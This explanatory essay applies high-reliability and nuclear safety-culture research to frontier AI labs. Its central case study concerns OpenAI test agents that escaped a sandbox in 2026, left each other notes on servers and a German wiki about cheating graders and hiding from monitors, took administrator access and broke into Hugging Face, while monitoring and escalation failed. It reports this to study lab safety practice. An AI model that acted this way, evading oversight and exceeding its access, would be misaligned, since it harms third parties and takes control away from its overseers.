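# High-reliability practice and safety culture as models for frontier AI developers

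## What are high-reliability organizations and safety culture, and who proposed them for AI?

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than would be expected from its exposure to hazards. The usual examples are US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power plants. Safety culture, a related idea from the nuclear industry, means the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as meeting a production schedule. Both ideas date from the 1980s. Since 2018, some computer scientists, safety researchers and former AI company employees have argued that organizations building or using powerful AI should work the same way.

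### The Berkeley studies

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant five years earlier. Perrow argued that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and their processes are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a small local problem and the operators' misunderstanding of what the plant was doing quickly led to a crisis.

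Some organizations were performing better than Perrow's theory would predict. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying them in the mid-1980s, and the organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group deliberately started with organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not. They chose aircraft carrier flight operations, the federal air traffic control system, and a unit of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In its early account, the group described the PG&E unit as the management of the power grid, but in her later history, Roberts identified it as the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

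The carriers were the hardest case to explain, because under ordinary organizational theory they should perform badly. Air traffic controllers stay in their jobs for years and keep aircraft miles apart, with a wide margin for safety, but a carrier has neither advantage. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a ship that replaces almost its entire crew about every forty months and launches and recovers jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons. Much of the crew is around twenty years old. No two carriers are quite alike, and nobody has written down how the whole operation fits together.

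Part of the explanation was that the Navy's steep hierarchy flattened during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flights if they saw a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might review the decision, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. High turnover also seemed to help, because it meant that nearly everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another, and people kept re-examining procedures that a settled workforce would have stopped noticing.

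The ships also relied on redundancy, with more than one person or device backing up each critical step. The cables that stop a landing jet run to four separate engines, and a different team sets each engine by hand for the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the crew called out and repeated the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million individual settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a wrong setting. Experienced officers and chiefs guessed that six or seven errors that serious had occurred across the entire fleet in twenty years.

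That record is impressive but incomplete. Wrong settings caught in time were not reportable, so the Navy did not log them. Nobody could say how often the cross-checks had been needed or how close they had come to failing.

The reliability was also easier to lose than the landing record suggests. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's pre-deployment training to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to crew and equipment. *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, around the time of the research. Rochlin and colleagues thought the accident might be partly due to an exercise that combined two usually held separately.

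### The five principles

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld turned this work into a general account of what people in such organizations do from moment to moment. They named five processes that together produce what they called collective mindfulness, meaning close awareness of detail combined with the ability to act on it. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, says the five processes became one of the most widely used vocabularies among safety practitioners.

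*Preoccupation with failure* is the habit of treating every small fault as possible evidence of a larger weakness in the system. This includes near misses, which are events that chance or a remaining safeguard kept from causing serious harm. In one example from the paper, a sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded every aircraft. Organizations with this habit also distrust success, because it breeds complacency. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the same ideas from Finland's transport agency, describes managers who assume that each day will be a bad one, though it adds that this mindset is hard to maintain.

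*Reluctance to simplify* means resisting the first convenient label for a problem. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA staff classified the damage to the orbiter as a tile problem, meaning a maintenance matter, which made it look less important than it was. HROs try to counter this by having people with different training examine the same event and argue about it.

*Sensitivity to operations* is attention to what the system is doing right now, rather than what the plan says it should be doing. On a carrier, the people bringing in an aircraft talk constantly over several channels, which sounds like chatter to an outsider. Experienced crew barely listen to the content until something departs from the expected routine, and then they react almost at once.

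*Commitment to resilience* is the capacity to contain and recover from surprises that planning did not prevent. Most carrier officers know several jobs besides their own and could take them over in an emergency. A carrier has only one center from which officers direct the ship in combat, but each task done there has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or in the battle group.

*Deference to expertise* lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. The standard example is the deck sailor who halts flights. The 1999 paper called this process "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe adopted the plainer name in a later book. The process applies mainly in emergencies and when work is fast-paced. Roberts notes that decisions in these organizations follow the hierarchy during routine periods.

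### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The Berkeley group began by studying successful organizations, but the term "safety culture" came out of the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened a review, and its expert advisory group, INSAG, used the term in the summary report. It spread quickly through the nuclear industry, although no one had settled what it meant or how an inspector could tell whether a plant had a safety culture.

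INSAG tried to fix this in its fourth report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance". The ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a radiation-protection glossary, gives the IAEA's 2016 wording, which is nearly the same but covers protection and safety in general instead of nuclear plant safety.

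INSAG's definition calls for both structure and attitude. Managers have to build the structure by writing a safety policy that overrides production and project schedules where necessary and by drawing clear lines of responsibility. In large organizations, they also set up an internal unit that scrutinizes safety practices and reports to senior management. Staff have to work within that structure with a questioning attitude, because INSAG thought that following good procedures mechanically was not enough.

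Attitudes are hard to inspect, and the advisory group expected every operator to reply that it already followed the practices described. INSAG-4 therefore describes visible signs from which an assessor can infer attitudes, and ends with a list of questions for organizations to ask themselves. The experts wrote the document in the present tense, as if plants already followed its practices, and explained that they hoped to promote these practices. INSAG-4 is therefore a standard that experienced people drew up after a catastrophe, and it contains no measurements showing that plants that meet it have fewer accidents.

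### How strong the evidence is

The HRO studies contain a lot of observation. The Berkeley researchers followed two carriers, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. At first they found questionnaires and formal interviews of little use, because they did not know enough to ask good questions. They produced intensive case studies of three organizations, all chosen because they were thought to perform well.

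Roberts, one of the founders, acknowledges that most HRO research "selects on the dependent variable", as statisticians put it. Researchers pick organizations they already believe to be reliable and then look for what those organizations have in common. If all three have elaborate cross-checks, accident-prone organizations may have them too, so nobody can tell whether the cross-checks made the difference without a matched group of accident-prone organizations for comparison.

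The group also studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. Flight operations are one of many things a carrier does, and the carrier is one part of a navy. A very reliable unit can evidently belong to a much less reliable company. One of PG&E's units was a model of reliability, but Roberts lists the explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, among cases where an organization failed to operate reliably.

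Because the researchers knew little about these organizations' histories, they could not always tell which practices were useful and which were left over from the past. Roberts tells a story, probably apocryphal, about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with an arm out and a fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war pointed out that the soldier was holding the horses. A new industry that copies an HRO's habits may also copy practices that no longer serve a purpose.

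Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a high-reliability organization (HRO), though Rochlin proposed a list of criteria in 1993. Under these, an HRO must stay safe to be allowed to keep operating, must also deliver a high level of service, and cannot easily trade one for the other. It manages its technology in real time, and the public quickly notices its lapses. It is also reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error will leave no chance to try again. This last criterion has mattered most in the argument about AI. The label has also come to be used in marketing, and Weick has complained that it encourages organizations to think of reliability as an honor they can win and then stop worrying about.

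*High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay comparing the Berkeley school with Perrow's, leaves open whether the HRO ideal is "more chimera than reality". That description seems too harsh for the aircraft carriers, whose landing record is real. But the studies offer only plausible mechanisms and don't estimate how much any single practice lowers the accident rate. An AI company that adopted the five principles would be relying on a reasonable analogy rather than a tested result.

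### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters, and adjusting the parameters until the model predicts well, follows instructions and completes tasks. The developer has to test the model to find out what it does, because nobody writes its behavior line by line. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, often inside a test environment, or sandbox, which is a restricted computer system meant to keep the model from reaching the outside world. Employees may use a new model in their own work before any customer sees it, often as an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal. The company then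 releases the model to the public and usually starts on a stronger one. An accident could begin at any of these stages, including the ones before release.

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level requires. The first appeared in September 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. The policies cover testing for severe risks, information security, deployment safeguards, and accountability. These frameworks belong to the structural half of INSAG's definition, but a published policy cannot establish whether a company also has the attitudes in the other half.

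### Who proposed the model for AI

The first proposal concerned the users of AI more than its makers. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, started from the premise that a human organization deploys every AI system, and that in high-risk settings the people and the machine together must be highly reliable. His precedent was the US Navy, which reportedly adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers, ships with an automated defense system, after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner.

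Dietterich drew three lessons. First, engineers should build the five principles into AI systems, so that each system monitors its own behavior and that of the people around it for anomalies and near misses. Second, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. Third, the AI should monitor its human team for overconfidence and complacency, and be able to halt operations when it finds them.

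Dietterich used face recognition to test the second lesson. Across fifteen deployments, police in South Wales had correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were wrong. He thought a careful police force could manage even that error rate by having people check every alert. But an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check an alert, and Dietterich could not imagine an organizational design that would solve this.

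By 2023 attention had moved to the developers. In a survey of how AI could cause catastrophes, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors listed weak organizational safety as one of four main sources of risk, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and AI systems that escape control. They counted it separately because, in their view, accidents such as Chernobyl and the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* had happened without strong competitive pressure. One of their AI examples was a minor accident at OpenAI. Researchers tidying up code flipped the sign of a training reward, and a model meant to write uplifting text was trained overnight to produce obscene and hateful text, and nobody stopped it.

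They asked developers to produce positive evidence of safety before training begins, hire outside teams to attack their models, and release models in stages. They wanted a chief risk officer to review major decisions, an internal audit team to report directly to the board, and at least 30% of research scientists to work on safety. They also called for defence in depth, which means using several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to an accident. They recommended HRO habits, especially preoccupation with failure, but warned that these would not solve every problem with a technology that its makers understand much less well than engineers understand reactors.

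Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, started from some developers' plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to stop if it looked dangerous. Arnold pointed out that this only works if the organization is able to stop. Somebody has to ask before each step whether the next system is safe to run, and an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility. Everyone with power in the company, including senior engineers, should regard being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. Arnold asked leaders to make this organizational readiness one of their top three priorities; his impression was that they ranked it around seventh. He thought new companies should stay small until their culture was sound, and large ones should begin changing immediately. He urged speed partly because one American hospital group that set out to copy HROs had needed about eight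 years to bring down its rate of serious safety events, by its own figures, which he was not sure he believed.

David Manheim argued the same year that other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but otherwise they turn into box-ticking. He called for real commitment from industry leaders and for methods that anticipate risks, such as structured risk analysis, adversarial testing and audits. He and Arnold both doubted that practices from other industries would transfer easily.

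The argument reached the general press in 2026, when David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson wants the industry to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes the demand that releases of frontier models have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also points AI companies to the nuclear industry for lessons.

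Robinson charges that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). This is close to the learning method that Rochlin's criteria rule out for an HRO's main task, though Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy had also worked out many of its carrier methods by trial and error. But a carrier crew coming out of the shipyard spends weeks handling single aircraft before gradually adding more, so the ship can survive most of the errors the crew learns from.

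In a statement urging Congress to act before it adjourns, OpenAI called for clear incident-reporting rules, greater national preparedness, and shared measures of progress toward AI that improves itself. It wants frontier safety requirements to apply to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems and to exempt startups and small developers.

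## What warning signs did OpenAI miss before its agents breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the same behavior in May, June and early July. OpenAI has since published enough dates to show roughly who noticed what, so we can compare the case with the habits that the Berkeley researchers described.

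### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off so that the scores reflect a model's full abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they learned to leave one another notes on it.

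OpenAI later brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Those agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

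Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI's technical report describes them as hunting for answers online, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were out of bounds and carried on anyway, while others declined to join in.

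The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts the first note on the package server. |
| Around May 26 | Agents reach the internet. An internal team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the package server. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
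| July 4–5 | Agent traffic knocks the server out. Responders find the break-in and take the server offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents get online again and start a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| July 19 | A second security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests. |
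| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face incident, tells the company, and discloses its role publicly the next day. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

### What staff saw, and why the work continued

Of the warning signs, the late May observation is the least explained. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts names the team that saw the agents communicating and getting online, or describes what the team did next. Agents kept using the server to reach outside systems in June.

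A fault that nobody fixed in May might have helped teach the next model to exploit such faults, a risk that does not arise from ignoring a faulty valve. The model that later led the attack was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and some of the training rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that agents had probed off-limits systems more often as training progressed, and that serious cases of unauthorized communication had also become more common.

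The clearest missed chance came on June 27, because the responders correctly identified what was happening. After a security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, they linked it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. On-call staff still advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI gives no reason. One guess is that traffic that looked like hacking seemed normal once they knew it came from a hacking test.

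The tests continued until a crash interrupted them. When responders looked into the outage on July 5, they found that someone had created an unauthorized account and taken administrator-level control of the server. They treated this as a serious break-in, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the agents' message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the board existed, or see why it mattered that agents were talking to each other, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents were online by another route.

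OpenAI then failed to notice the attack itself. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced its incident, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. The alert on July 19 came only because agents had by then begun attacking OpenAI's research systems. Otherwise, Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI first, since its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server.

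The behavior leading up to the breach was less rare than the breach itself, which may have been, as OpenAI says, an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of circumstances. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. It isn't clear how many of those researchers knew this before July.

### The wiki incident and the employees' emails

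Agents had also been leaving notes in public. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. For about two months, agents had used its pages to swap tips on cheating in tests, hacking, and hiding their behavior from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. In June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the site's moderators began deleting the pages, and one agent posted a workaround for the others.

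The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had found it and shut it down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees' accusation was about executives. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. The company has not said when it learned about the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether it ignored a warning before July or discovered the activity afterward and kept it to itself.

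A more direct accusation against management came on September 29, in a New York Times story that also ran as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees had emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

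The Times reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly well supported, but the claim that nothing changed depends on the employees' account. The employees' warning was accurate, since OpenAI later listed missing monitoring among the causes of the breach. But the story doesn't show that the release schedule led to the decisions of June 27 or July 7. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a launch date can't fully explain why OpenAI kept testing it.

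OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered in general terms. He said the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

### OpenAI's diagnosis and what it changed

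OpenAI first blames the models' behavior. It found that they cheated to earn rewards, kept trying impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted other agents' goals. It also admits to two organizational failures.

One warning sign was a gap in monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run them on the tests in question. Switching off safeguards that block a model's actions makes sense to measure its full ability, but leaving off the monitors is harder to defend, because an agent can score just as well while a monitor reads its reasoning.

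OpenAI also failed to pass warnings on. It published a technical report and a shorter summary on the same day, and accepted more blame in the summary. The summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could" instead of "should".

The new rule for severe alerts addresses the failure on June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A monitor now pages researchers and security engineers, at any hour for the worst cases. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviors require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. It is building tools to halt a whole category of tests at once, which would eventually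 shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

Other changes amount to defence in depth. Risky workloads must now run in more isolated test environments, with separate network controls that should hold even if one layer fails. Monitors must cover all training and testing in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it. It locked away the research model and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

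There are reasons to doubt how much the monitoring will help. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to train its monitors to spot this kind of behavior, so catching the same incident on a replay is a weak test of whether they would catch a different one. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found that the chain of thought of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior, so monitoring may be getting less useful as the company relies on it more heavily.

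### How far the outside investigation went

OpenAI voluntarily invited the three researchers and set the dates they could examine, June 26 through July 13. Their terms, which Redwood Research also published, limited them to those dates and to seven agreed questions about the models and the test. Almost all the data they reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The review's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and planned fixes, the events in May, and the takeover of OpenAI's systems after July 13.

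They had a good deal of access within those limits. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, and they interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They needed those models to get through the data, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze an attack in which other copies of the same model had taken part. They acknowledged that they could not rule out deception by the agents doing the analysis.

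OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The researchers stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

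Critics blamed the arrangement more than the researchers. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune it was like investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal wanted dozens of people with no relationship to OpenAI to investigate for as long as they needed. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained to OpenAI about the investigation's narrow scope. METR itself has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would let outsiders search training data to see how often similar behavior had occurred before.

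The outside report covers the agents' actions well, but it is less useful for understanding the organization because it does not cover why the on-call staff let the run continue or what happened to the observation in May. On those points, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account and what employees have told reporters.

### The five principles

OpenAI did poorly by the standard of *preoccupation with failure*. Staff saw the agents misbehaving twice before the outage, and as far as OpenAI's accounts show, neither sighting led them to stop anything. On the carrier described earlier, every aircraft was grounded over a single lost tool. According to the Business Standard text of the Times story, outside security researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI said it initially disregarded them. Staff may have grown used to models cheating, which OpenAI describes as a long-standing problem across the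 field, but nobody has published what the responders were thinking or how many similar alerts they had investigated and rightly dismissed. The signals also stand out more in hindsight than they would have at the time.

OpenAI's handling of the wiki is the best evidence that the company failed to show *reluctance to simplify*. As SiliconANGLE reports, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has an established response process. It saw the wiki activity as another case of a kind of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that it had already documented in research. Yet in both cases agents had used someone else's system to coordinate cheating. NASA's "tile problem" label had a similar effect before the loss of *Columbia*. Staff may have made the same mistake in the July 5 response, fixing a software flaw without asking why the agents had been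 looking for one. OpenAI now accepts that such behavior does not always fit its safety or security categories.

OpenAI showed the least *sensitivity to operations* in its riskiest work. The agents were practicing attacks with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI was not monitoring their reasoning. They were online for eleven days before the alert of July 19. After OpenAI reported shutting down the whole family of research models, it found another version still running on July 29. The company seems not to have known everything that was running on its own machines.

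OpenAI did better on *commitment to resilience*, at least once it understood what it was facing. It told Hugging Face within a day of connecting the two incidents, went public the day after, and had stopped all work on the main model by July 25. It was slower to contain the agents. OpenAI's event log records the July 19 alert at 12:03 UTC and the first move to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Faster shutdown tools might have prevented some of that, but OpenAI was still building them in August.

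The evidence on *deference to expertise* is mixed. Staff close to the work seem to have made the June 27 decision, with no sign that a senior manager overruled them. But they may have lacked the right expertise, since judging agents that coordinate in secret takes knowledge of alignment as well as network security. OpenAI says as much in general terms, and now wants both kinds of specialist involved. In the case of the emails, people who knew about the problem told their superiors, who responded by citing the release schedule, whereas a sailor on a carrier deck can stop flights without asking permission.

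Whether staff will speak up next time is now in dispute. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that their abrupt dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

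## What would an AI developer run on high-reliability principles do differently?

By early July 2026, OpenAI staff had collectively seen most of the signs that the company's agents were out of bounds, but no single team had seen them all. A developer run on high-reliability principles would address that problem through ordinary management decisions about who is on shift, what they can see, what they have practiced and whose judgment counts in the middle of the night. Preoccupation with failure, one of the five principles, gives people a reason to look for such signs. The other four are easier to write into software and job descriptions.

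### Test scores and safety findings

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. In a meeting, people can easily go from a good score on a benchmark for harmful behavior to "the model is safe". A developer that followed the principle of reluctance to simplify would refuse to draw that conclusion. A benchmark tests the model by itself, but an accident may come from the model in combination with its tools, its permissions and the people around it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares the AI industry with past disasters, lists equating good benchmark scores with safety among the signs that an organization perceives risk poorly.

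Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that went wrong, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without trying to leave its test environment, the result is still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3 attempts per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, 10,000 agents doing one task each might make 30 attempts. This calculation assumes that real work resembles the test and that the model behaves the same way in both, but Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behavior during evaluation.

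A high-reliability developer would have people read the failed cases one by one before anyone quoted the score. It would choose readers with different training, since a security engineer might recognize an attempted break-in where a machine-learning researcher sees a bug. The write-up would list the conditions nobody had tested. According to Traficom, staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant similarly remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail.

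Someone outside the team would then try to reproduce the result, which seems to be rare in published research. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person classified all the papers, but even at the top of Navaie's margin of error, only about 28% of papers would cite such a test.

Organizations can be tempted to change a test that gives a bad result. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI developer could similarly rewrite a benchmark that its model had failed. A careful developer that revised a benchmark would keep the old version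 and publish the model's scores on both.

### Who watches a run

Sensitivity to operations requires somebody to see the whole system. If researchers watch only the training score, infrastructure engineers only the machines and security staff only the network, agents can do something nobody intended without any group noticing a problem. An AI developer could sensibly start with one shared display of how many agents are running, which systems they can reach, which safeguards are switched off and which activity is unmonitored.

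The people on shift would also distrust the network diagram, because thousands of agents looking for a way out of a test environment are likely to find a connection it omits. Karl Weick told Coutu in *Sense and Reliability* that nuclear workers who have to shut down an air supply don't rely on the blueprints. They look for valves and pipes that someone may have added after the blueprints were drawn.

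The carrier comparison is weaker for monitoring. A dozen people on a ship can all hear the same call, but people can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so software has to do most of the watching. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who only back up an automatic system tend to grow complacent and lose track of what it is doing. A developer could plant fake incidents in the monitoring system to check whether anyone responds.

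Operators would also get plenty of real practice, if California's figures are right. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and the count doesn't separate minor slips from serious attacks.

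### Practicing shutdown and rollback

Stopping a large run is hard because agents may be spread over several clusters, some jobs restart automatically, and copies of the model may be running elsewhere, as OpenAI discovered on July 29. A developer that took resilience seriously would stop real runs on purpose, without warning, and time how long the last agent took to go idle. It would also practice rollback, returning to an earlier saved copy of a model or computer system. The exercise would show whether the saved copies work and whether anyone can tell which one predates the problem. It would also remind people what rollback can't undo, such as messages that agents have left on someone else's server.

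Practice may make people more willing to notice trouble. Weick argues that people tend to see only the problems they have some way of handling. In his example, pediatricians and radiologists in Boulder, Colorado, began to recognize child abuse in the 1960s only after social workers joined their teams, because the doctors hadn't known what to do about it before. Similarly, an engineer who can pause forty agents for ten minutes has much less reason to settle for an innocent explanation than one whose only option is to kill an expensive run.

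The rehearsals would need to vary, since Weick also warns that a detailed plan discourages people from looking for anything that contradicts it.

### Whose judgment counts

Vogel's *Crisis is routine for carrier crew* describes an F-14 returning to the carrier *Carl Vinson* with failed hydraulics. The second-in-command of the ship's control tower asked a liaison officer from the jet's squadron rapid questions, such as whether the pilot could lower the flaps and how far the wings were swept. The tower crew were still running the landing, but they needed answers from someone who knew the aircraft.

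At an AI developer, the person with the most relevant expertise might be the junior engineer who built the test environment. Deference to expertise would mean writing down before each run whom to wake for each kind of problem, and letting that person's judgment outweigh a research director's until morning. This is harder for an AI developer than it was for the Navy, which had flown F-14s for decades, because a model in training may be only a few days old. Nobody knows it well, and the best expert available may be whoever has read the most transcripts that week.

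### One overnight run in two labs

Suppose a lab is training a model overnight by running several thousand agents on programming tasks, with one engineer on call. At 11:10 p.m. the engineer notices that twelve agents have opened a folder of passwords belonging to another project. The training score is climbing normally.

The people at the ordinary lab in the table are equally competent, but they have the habits that Weick (2007) describes in troubled organizations. They accept simple diagnoses, take frontline work for granted and treat recovery as routine.

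| Time | Ordinary lab | High-reliability lab |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | The engineer starts the shift with a one-line message saying that everything looks fine. | The outgoing engineer spends ten minutes explaining what changed that day and which safeguards are off. |
| 11:10 p.m. | The engineer sees the twelve agents, searches old messages and finds a colleague who dismissed something similar as harmless cheating. | The engineer sees the twelve agents, writes down what they did without naming a cause, and calls the security engineer on duty. |
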